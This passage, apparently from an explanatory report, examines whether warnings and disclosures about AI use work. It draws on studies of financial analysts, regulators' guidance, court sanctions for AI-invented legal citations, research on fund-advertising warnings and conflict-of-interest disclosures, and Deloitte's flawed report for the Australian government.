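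The decline in accuracy came mainly from analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. A machine-learning program that used the same information lost no accuracy, which suggests that the information was sound but the analysts had too little attention to process it. The first abstract by Xue and colleagues put the rise in forecast errors at 59%, but the September 2026 abstract omits that figure and ties the decline to analysts under heavy demands. The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet, but not who had used Mercury. If the researchers' interpretation is right, these analysts would have little attention to spare for checking the AI's output, even if a label told them to.

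AI can also reduce bias. In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang found that analysts at brokerages with greater AI integration issued more accurate earnings forecasts, and attributed this partly to less optimism and less decision fatigue. The benefit was larger for analysts with less experience of the company. Brokerages that invest heavily in AI may be better run in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment would be. Still, it is evidence against the claim that AI always inflates forecasts. The effect probably depends on whether the tool reduces or increases an analyst's workload.

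Auditors have shown the opposite problem to the executives in the Nvidia experiment. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment that varied the source of evidence contradicting an estimate under audit. Auditors discounted the same evidence more heavily when they believed it came from an AI system rather than a human specialist, according to the summary by Commerford and Holman (2022) in *Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists*. An auditor who discounts sound evidence this way may let a company keep an inflated figure on its books.

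The Wisconsin School of Business reports an experiment in which managers being audited considered evidence about the value of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted a figure nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Managers at companies that used less AI trusted the two sources almost equally. By contrast, the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes research in which investors found human analysts most believable, then humans working with AI, then AI alone.

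These results matter for labels because naming AI as the source can itself work like a warning. Auditors gave the same evidence less weight when it was attributed to AI, whereas managers used to AI gave AI-attributed evidence more weight. Neither group was responding to how likely the particular evidence was to be wrong.

Disclosing that an adviser has a motive to mislead may not help either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people online chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers paid to persuade had significantly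 less effect. The participants weren't finance professionals, and the disclosure covered the bank's motive rather than the chatbot's error rate, but a disclosure should have had about its best chance of working here, because one fund was clearly better.

Almost all of this evidence concerns single decisions. Powell points out in *Cognitive surrender* that no study has yet followed investors over the long term to compare the portfolios of those who use AI and those who don't.

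### What financial regulators ask of firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, mainly asks firms to supervise their use of generative AI. *GenAI*, a new section of its 2026 oversight report, explains that FINRA's existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system, and firms should consider how they will comply before testing or deploying a tool. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's expectations include controls for hallucinations and bias and continuing human monitoring of model output.

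The supervision rule is binding, but much of the detail is advice. *FINRA Flags GenAI Risks In Annual Oversight Report* (Jarvis, 2025) quotes FINRA as saying that firms "may want to consider" company-wide supervisory processes for generative AI.

European regulators have taken a similar approach. The European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms in May 2024 that their duty to act in clients' best interests applies in full when they use AI. It asked firms to match their controls and testing to the risk, and to tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has relied on its existing rules, and in 2025 it set up a scheme to help firms test AI systems. Regulators have long required warnings in fund advertising, but their guidance on AI puts most of the burden on the firm that chooses and supervises the tool.

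FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. The report focuses particularly on agents, which carry out several steps with little or no human involvement and can make further errors based on a hallucinated one. FINRA suggests keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change customer accounts, logging their activity in detail, and deciding in advance who can shut them down. Warning labels may not help with agents, because there may be no one reading each answer before the software acts on it.

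## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers keep filing citations that AI invented, including some whose firms had told them in writing to check. These citations should be among the easiest AI errors to catch. A lawyer can look up a court case in a minute or two, whereas the executives who forecast Nvidia's share price had to wait a month to find out whether ChatGPT had misled them.

### Mata v. Avianca

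The problem became widely known through a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal case law through their research subscription, so they asked ChatGPT for precedents. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations from them. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

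One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had replied that it was. He told the court he had not realised it could make cases up. ChatGPT's opening screen carried a warning at the time that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". But a reader could easily take this general warning to mean a wrong date or a muddled rule, rather than an entirely invented judicial opinion with named judges.

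In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, largely because the lawyers had stood by the fake cases after others challenged them. Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about the case when it broke, had hoped the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but later called that assumption naive.

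### What the database can and can't show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started his database of such decisions in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a real problem. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the database held 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, he also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that the party had used AI.

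The total includes people representing themselves and lawyers with no recorded professional sanction, though it is often mistaken for a count of punished lawyers. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Of the 587, 116 record a professional sanction. Where a lawyer's entry gives a dollar amount, the median is $3,000.

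The worldwide quarterly count has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Better models are a plausible cause, but part of the decline is probably due to delays in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and 23 November but listed only 117 for the whole quarter so far, so some of the additions must be from earlier quarters. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more.

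The bigger limitation is that nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. If there were 100,000 in the third quarter, 376 decisions would be just under 0.4% of them, but if there were 10,000, the share would be almost 4%. The database also leaves out invented cases that no judge or opponent noticed, and those that a judge handled without writing about them. The 885 entries for people representing themselves therefore don't show that they are more careless than lawyers, because they may use AI more or get caught more often.

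The count does show that invented citations kept appearing in court filings after the problem was publicized. A close look at a few cases is more useful for understanding why warnings and policies failed.

### A Mississippi case with invented citations on both sides

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Louisiana lawyer sued a Mississippi city for breach of contract over legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cases cited in the briefs, four in the city's filings and two in Withers's. All four lawyers first learned from her order that their own filings cited fake cases, which suggests that neither side had looked up the cases the other cited either.

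Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted the filings and a Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, who also signed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order*, dated 8 June 2026, records what each of them had been told and what each left undone:

| Lawyer | Policy or training in place | Check skipped | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Wilson, drafted for Withers | No policy at her one-person firm | Looking up the cases in an AI-written draft | $2,500 fine, two-year bar from the district, course on AI ethics |
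| Shauncey Ridgeway, local counsel for Withers | Firm policy on AI | Checking citations in drafts she had discussed with Wilson | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
| Kathryn Williams, drafted for the city | Firm policy requiring independent verification, plus courses that covered AI | Looking up the cases her research tool supplied | $3,500 fine, two-year bar from the district |
| Mark McClinton, local counsel for the city | No policy at his two-lawyer firm | Reading the filings that carried his signature | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

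Williams had the most formal protection. She was a partner in a firm whose policy was that lawyers should verify the software's output, and most of the courses she attended in 2025 touched on AI. Her firm had bought the software for the states where it usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. The judge found that Williams used it despite knowing this.

Williams also stressed that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for that and quoted an Alabama judge's view that leniency on this ground would strengthen the "siren call of unverified AI for lawyers who are already confident". Confirmation bias could discourage such lawyers from checking the AI's output.

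Wilson told the judge that she hadn't known AI could invent cases, and the judge did not believe her. She apologised at the hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained more nonexistent cases and statutes. A judge's order listing a lawyer's own fake citations is about as specific as a warning can be, so a line of text under a chatbot's reply seems unlikely to do better. A lack of information can't explain Wilson's second offence, though she is only one lawyer and perhaps an unusual one.

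The clients also faced consequences. Aycock cancelled the trial, which was due to begin in March, and both sides had 60 days to find new lawyers, though Withers could instead continue without one.

### A correction that only removed the quotation marks

The lawyers in Mississippi would have caught their errors by searching for the case names. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate cases, finding the errors also required reading the cited cases. The judge, Will (2026), writes that the defendants told the court on 27 January that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' counsel admitted revising the text with generative AI, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version.

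The correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements but left the statements in. For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. That case is real, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not state that principle.

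*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer who signed the brief, Richard Rollo, headed the AI subcommittee at his firm. He drafted and condensed arguments with help from Perplexity Enterprise, an AI-based search product. The firm had not cleared it for everyone to use, and Rollo was in charge of testing it. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations. Rollo filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

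The firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, had a policy from July 2025 requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness. More than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. In November 2026 Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm, because she accepted its policy and training as exceptional circumstances. She did not order him to take another course, since he had already taken several and helped to lead the firm's own. Brinsa writes that the training protected the firm but did not keep errors out of the brief.

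Rollo surely knew that language models hallucinate, so greater awareness would have added little. The failure was in verification. The policy assigned this job to an experienced lawyer, but in practice more junior people did it, and he didn't recheck their work. Even after the other side pointed out specific errors, either nobody compared the corrected sentences with the opinions they described, or nobody acted on the comparison.

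### How often legal research tools are wrong

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have tried to reduce invented citations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a database of real documents and a language model then writes an answer from what it finds. In the best-known test of these products, published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. The rate for GPT-4 without a legal database was 43%. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if the source it cited did not support it, so many of these errors involved real cases.

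Those tests date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current products. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI. The four AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. A lawyer who disagrees with such a tool on a research question can't assume the tool is wrong, so a warning that only made lawyers more dismissive of its answers could worsen their research.

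The newest benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, tests whole briefs. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose case law database Harvey used to build the test.

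These mistakes are much harder to catch than invented cases. A free lookup tool will show that a case does not exist. To find out that a later court overturned a real case, lawyers need a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated each decision, and they usually have to pay for it. If a brief misdescribes a case, someone has to read the case carefully to notice. An unnecessary concession may be visible only to a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute. As models invent fewer cases, a growing share of their errors are ones that a quick search won't find.

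Lawyers still need to check the output when they buy a specialised product. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool from the publisher of the legal database Westlaw, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk persists with products from trusted providers. Vaquill found that 117 of the 587 American entries for lawyers name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many lawyers use each product, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers which is safer.

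### Experiments with law students

Randomised trials help explain why lawyers keep using these tools despite the risk. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz (2023) had law students complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

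A later trial with better tools found larger benefits. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, assigned 127 law students to complete six tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with a retrieval-based legal tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and significantly raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but left some hallucinations in their work. Those who used Vincent handed in about as many hallucinations as students working without AI.

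The choice of tool therefore affected how many errors remained in the finished work, even though similar people checked it. The trials compared tools rather than warnings, so they can't show whether a label would have reduced the errors further. The students also had no client, filing deadline or judge, so a practising lawyer's incentives to check could be stronger or weaker.

Senior lawyers' comments about their colleagues are more worrying, though they are weaker evidence. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* summarises a consultancy's interviews with 16 leaders of commercial law firms. Based on these interviews, the consultancy warned that dependence on AI is impairing judgment, especially among junior lawyers. The interviews recorded opinions and did not test anyone's judgment. Also, the lawyers most at fault in the Mississippi and Delaware cases were not juniors.

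### Professional duties and sanctions

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national organisation for US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion on how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. It covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, supervision and fees. Lawyers who manage firms "must establish clear policies" on the use of generative AI, as quoted by Vaquill, while the amount of checking a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task. That flexibility is sensible, since a reworded paragraph needs less checking than a list of precedents, but it leaves lawyers who are in a hurry to decide how much to check.

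Williams's firm and Rollo's both had the kind of policy the ABA recommends, but courts judge the individual who signs. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Good faith is no defence. Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts have treated false authorities as a professional's failure to verify, not as an excusable tool error. A disclaimer on the chatbot therefore does little to protect the lawyer, and may make it harder to plead ignorance.

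Penalties for broadly similar mistakes vary widely. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge sitting in Delaware, declined to sanction a contrite lawyer but warned him against repeating the mistake. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and fined their lead lawyer $15,500, using a formula that sets an amount for each fake citation and each fake quotation. The treatment of local counsel also varies. The two in Mississippi paid $1,000 each and lost the case, whereas a magistrate judge in Delaware fined two lawyers but spared their local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

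Much of the variation in penalties depends on what lawyers do once someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief with 21 errors. Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026) quotes the judges as calling her explanations "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable". They added that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It made a similar remark about candour.

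Rewarding lawyers who admit to invented citations helps courts correct the record, but it gives lawyers little extra reason to check the cases before filing. Suppose that checking a brief takes three hours of a lawyer's time, worth $900. If skipping the check carried a 1% chance of a $3,000 fine, the expected fine would be only $30. Suspension, removal from a case and public embarrassment are much worse than the fine, so the actual incentive to check is stronger. But these consequences deter only a lawyer who thinks of them while working late on a draft that looks fine.

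### Should filers have to certify their citations?

Some judges have tried to make people check AI output before they file it. In 2023, shortly after the fake cases in *Mata* came to light, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output against a traditional legal source. Other orders apply to only one person. In *An v. Archblock* (2025), Vice Chancellor Will ordered a man representing himself to attach a sworn statement to any future filing he prepared with generative AI, according to Law360's *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings* (2025).

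These orders combine disclosure of AI use with certification, in which a specific person states that they did a specific check. Only certification directly addresses whether the cited cases exist. Disclosure may also change how readers regard sound work.

The argument for certification is that it replaces a vague duty with a specific one. Rule 11 requires a "reasonable inquiry," which leaves room for a lawyer to assume that a colleague has checked the citations. McClinton hadn't read some of the filings he let Williams sign in his name. If he had been required to certify that he had personally opened every cited case, he would have had to open them, refuse to certify, or lie. A certification form may also help people who represent themselves, who make up 59% of the American entries in the database and may never have heard of Rule 11.

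The Fifth Circuit proposed a certification rule for its whole region and received thirteen comments from judges, professors and practitioners. According to the court's *Fletcher* opinion (Fifth Circuit, 2026), many commenters objected that existing rules already require lawyers to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. The *Fletcher* case came later, but one bad brief can't show that a certificate would have prevented it.

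Differing local orders also create work and confusion. A lawyer who appears in several courts may have to disclose any use of AI in one, certify that citations were checked in another, and do neither in a third. It can also be unclear what counts as using AI. Social Science Space notes that even the proofreading program Grammarly appears among the tools in Charlotin's database, and a lawyer might not think of a spelling and grammar check as using AI. This is a good objection to rules that depend on AI use, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers all filings, such as the one UNC Law Library describes in a southern state, where filings must include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited".

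A certificate can also be false. In *An v. Archblock*, the litigant had insisted that he had confirmed all his citations, but he was wrong, according to Morris James (2025), a Delaware law firm. Requiring a sworn statement makes a false claim riskier but doesn't make anyone read more carefully. If every filing carried the same paragraph, lawyers could start pasting it in as automatically as they click past a disclaimer. A form that required a name and a date beside each citation would be harder to complete without thinking, but it would add paperwork for lawyers who already check.

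Neither side bases its case on a measured effect. Charlotin's database can't be used to measure one, because a court that adopts a certification rule may also look harder for fake cases and so record more of them. A fairer test would randomly sample filings from courts with and without a rule, before and after it took effect, and look up every citation. Researchers could automate much of this with the Free Law Project's software, which matches citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. People would still need to read the flagged filings, since a typing error or a gap in the database can also cause a flag. They would also need to read a sample of the unflagged filings to find real cases that the lawyer had misdescribed.

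## Mandated disclosures by fund sellers, advisers and professionals who use AI

Nobody has measured whether courts' orders on AI make filings more accurate, but researchers have tested older kinds of mandatory disclosure. For more than twenty years, American fund companies have had to print a warning in advertisements that quote past returns, and doctors, brokers and other advisers must often declare conflicts of interest. The experiments on these rules did not involve AI, so their results apply to AI only if people respond to a standard statement about it much as they do to one about investments.

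### The warning in fund advertisements

Mutual funds pool investors' money to buy shares or other assets. Share funds that beat their rivals for a few years generally don't keep doing so, but many investors expect them to, and fund companies advertise the funds with the best recent records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires advertisements that quote past returns to warn that past performance "does not guarantee future results".

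Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested this warning with an advertisement, modelled on a real one from *Money* magazine, for a fictional fund that had outperformed its peers. Each participant saw one version of the advertisement. Some versions had no warning, and the others had warnings that varied in strength and prominence. Participants then estimated the fund's future returns and how likely they were to invest. Those who saw the SEC's wording expected returns just as high as those who saw no warning, and were just as willing to invest.

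A stronger warning worked better. It advised readers not to expect the performance to continue, because funds that have outperformed their peers generally stop doing so and strong past performance "is often a matter of chance". *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015) reports that this warning lowered expectations and willingness to invest by 12% to 23%, depending on the measure. On some measures, participants disregarded the past returns completely.

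The word "guarantee" may be part of the problem. *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs* (Taha, 2019) argues that a warning that high past returns aren't guaranteed to continue can imply that they still predict future returns well. Later experiments support the view that readers understand the SEC's sentence but don't act on it. In *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021), participants chose between two funds with the same average return, one of which had risen steadily. They understood the disclosure but still expected winning runs to continue. Only wording that directly contradicted this belief weakened their preference for funds with longer runs. *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton) reports three experiments with 1,600 people, who kept chasing past performance despite the standard disclaimer, even with feedback over sixty choices.

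The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" has much the same weakness as the SEC's sentence. Few users expect the tool to be perfect, and the warning doesn't indicate whether it is wrong once in ten answers or once in a thousand. But copying the stronger fund warning would be riskier for AI, because users who ignored the tool would also lose its correct answers, while investors lose little by ignoring past returns.

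People may also believe a warning without acting on it. The finance magazine CFO describes an experiment in which some nonprofessional investors received a cautionary disclaimer with a beverage company's press release. They rated the information's reliability at 4.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.36 among other participants. Yet both groups cut their valuations by roughly the same amount, so a survey of trust alone would have made the disclaimer look effective.

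### When advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Unlike the SEC's warning, which concerns the product, conflict-of-interest rules concern the adviser, who can also respond to the disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely gave each of them a suggestion. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high guesses. They also paid a third group for high guesses, but told the guessers about this incentive.

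Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about the incentive and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers discounted the disclosed advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the extra $4, so disclosure raised their guesses.

Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the extra exaggeration. The first is moral licence. Most people are uncomfortable deceiving someone who trusts them by secretly inflating a figure, but once the listener knows about the incentive, the adviser can feel that the listener has had fair warning and is partly responsible for what happens next. The second is strategic. An adviser who expects the listener to adjust the figure down can start higher to make up for it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined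 both mechanisms.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can lower people's trust in advice while making them more likely to follow it. In experiments by Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain (2013), people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would have suggested that they thought the adviser was corrupt.

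Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, and some researchers think that feedback, sanctions and professional norms limit the harm in practice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the favourable experiments are often unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. In medicine, a conflicted adviser may be sincere and still biased, which patients find much harder to correct for. Cain has a stake in this dispute, but the point is good, and it applies even more to AI errors, which usually involve no intent to deceive.

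Moral licence is more likely than strategic exaggeration to affect professionals who use AI. A consultant gains nothing from an invented citation, and so has no strategic reason to exaggerate. But a consultant who has written "prepared with the assistance of AI" on the first page may feel that checking the footnotes is now partly the client's job. The coin-jar experiments make this plausible but don't test it, because their advisers had a financial reason to mislead, while a hurried consultant only has a reason to skip work.

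### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against disclosure rules in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book. They argue that such rules work only if people notice the information, understand it and use it well, often for a decision they would prefer not to study. Long disclosures overload readers, and even short, reasonable ones accumulate until nobody has time to read them all. Lawmakers keep adding more because a new disclosure rule costs the government little and looks like action.

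Readers have particular trouble with numbers. Taha cites a survey that asked three groups of highly educated adults three questions, such as how many of 1,000 lottery tickets would win if the chance of winning was 1%. Only 15% to 21% of each group answered all three correctly. Some readers would not understand a label that gave an AI tool's error rate as a percentage.

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green and a colleague reviewed 18 experiments relevant to mandatory disclaimers. They found that the messages tested increased confusion in all 18 experiments and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions.

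Supporters of disclosure can reply that the failures mostly involve vague or badly placed messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, has evidence on both vague and specific wording. For years it let advertisers feature unusually successful customers if they added a disclaimer such as "results not typical". In a study for the FTC, between 23% and 51% of people who saw such disclaimers still believed that at least half of new users would do about as well. The FTC withdrew this exemption in 2009.

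A specific figure worked better in another experiment for the FTC, in which people saw advertisements where customers of a weight-loss programme described losing 48 to 72 pounds. Without a disclosure, 39% thought that new users could expect to lose at least 40 pounds on average. When the advertisement added that the average user loses about 10 pounds in three months, only 10% did. For testimonials of 24 to 36 pounds, the disclosure reduced the share expecting a loss of at least 20 pounds from 67% to 46%, so almost half still expected at least twice the stated average.

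A disclosure's timing can matter even if the information is not new. Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer showed people the strong returns of two funds. Some participants also saw a note that these were 2 of the company's 30 funds, and they discounted the returns heavily. Those who didn't see the note also assumed that the company ran many funds, so the note worked by reminding people of this when they needed it. It had no significant effect on participants with below-median statistical reasoning.

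An AI version of the ten-pound disclosure would give a measured error rate for the task at hand, such as the share of case citations the tool invented in a recent test. A statement that a document "was prepared with AI" gives no such rate, so it is much closer to "results not typical". Providing the rate would require someone to test each tool on each kind of task and update the figure with every new model.

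### Trust in people who disclose that they used AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested how people react when someone discloses using AI, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell in all 13, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves.

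Trust fell even when people disclosed that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference, according to the journal's announcement, *New article in OBHDP* (2025). Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

These results don't show that people trusted the disclosers too little. If professors who grade with AI do make more mistakes, students should trust them less. Researchers can't say whether trust became better or worse calibrated without knowing how good the work was.

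Experiments with news come closer, because a headline can be checked. An article from the Darden School of Business describes research with more than 4,000 participants in which the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in news by 7 to 14 points, whether the news was true or false. Clients who have paid for advice have more at stake than news readers and more opportunity to ask questions, but a similar statement on a consultant's report would not help them tell sound passages from unsound ones either.

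Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined why disclosure reduces trust. It asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she was using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate. Some objected that it wasn't common practice, others that she was "taking the easy route" or being insincere towards the applicants. The researchers asked specifically about normality, usefulness and sincerity, so the answers can't show which objections people would have raised unprompted. In a separate experiment, disclosure made the AI user seem less typical, less committed and less authentic, which helped explain the fall in trust. These are mostly judgments about the person, and they would apply equally to a correct shortlist and a bad one.

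Disclosure could still be useful if it prompted readers to check the work. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared one-line and detailed AI disclosures on news articles and examined whether readers consulted the sources. In interviews, readers said their checking depended mainly on their interest in the topic and secondarily on trust. About two-thirds preferred detailed disclosures, and many of the others wanted a short line with details available on request. The study concludes that not every AI disclosure reduces trust, which is more encouraging than the Arizona results. But a busy client who finds the subject dull may check little with either format.

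### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025, and in late August the *Australian Financial Review* revealed that it contained many errors. An academic named Rudge had identified them, according to Fortune (2025).

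Emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom of information law describe the errors in Deloitte's report. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, citing one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. In its enquiry, the newspaper added that Deloitte had used this article to support a point about modular system design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

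In a second enquiry, included in another release from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the journalist points out that the report attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal judge's order. The order had no such paragraphs, the quotation was invented, and the report misspelled the judge's name.

The department had looked at the footnotes before publication, and on 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. That check didn't cover whether the cited works existed. After the story broke, the department compiled a spreadsheet of the citations and marked each as accurate or in need of review. This also caught small errors, including a Senate report attributed to the wrong committee and an article cited with its two authors' first names swapped.

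Deloitte was slow to explain the cause. It first apologised to the employment department for what it called poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September, it told a different department, Finance, that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, wrote back that nobody had told her department this. She also noted Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid it, about 22% of the contract's value. In its formal apology in October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

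The revised report of 26 September disclosed the use of an AI system, Azure OpenAI. Deloitte's covering letter describes the new text as a record of a tool that the department had agreed to and hosted itself, for the technical part of the review. The letter doesn't mention adding anything about the other uses:

| What staff used generative AI for | Had the department agreed to it? | Does Deloitte's letter list it as a new disclosure? | Did Deloitte link it to the errors? |
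|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing computer code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Completing and formatting citations | No | No | Yes |
| Summarising a court case | No | No | Yes |

A reader who used the disclosure to decide where to look for errors would have checked the code analysis and skipped the footnotes. A more useful disclosure would have listed the tasks AI did and who checked each one, but it still would not have shown which footnotes were false. Someone had to look up the cited works to find that out, and the person who first noticed the problem knew the field.

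Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since the review also drew on interviews and internal documents. But if the firm could replace or remove the invented sources without changing its findings, those sources had made the report look more authoritative without supporting its conclusions.

### What professionals gain by keeping quiet

A professional who uses AI can disclose it and lose some trust, or keep quiet and risk losing more. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust by 20 points and exposure by someone else lowers it by 40. Keeping quiet then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. Colleagues' attitudes are another reason to keep quiet. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that Duke researchers found people judged workers who used AI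 as less competent and less diligent, and judged them more harshly than workers who got help from a colleague.

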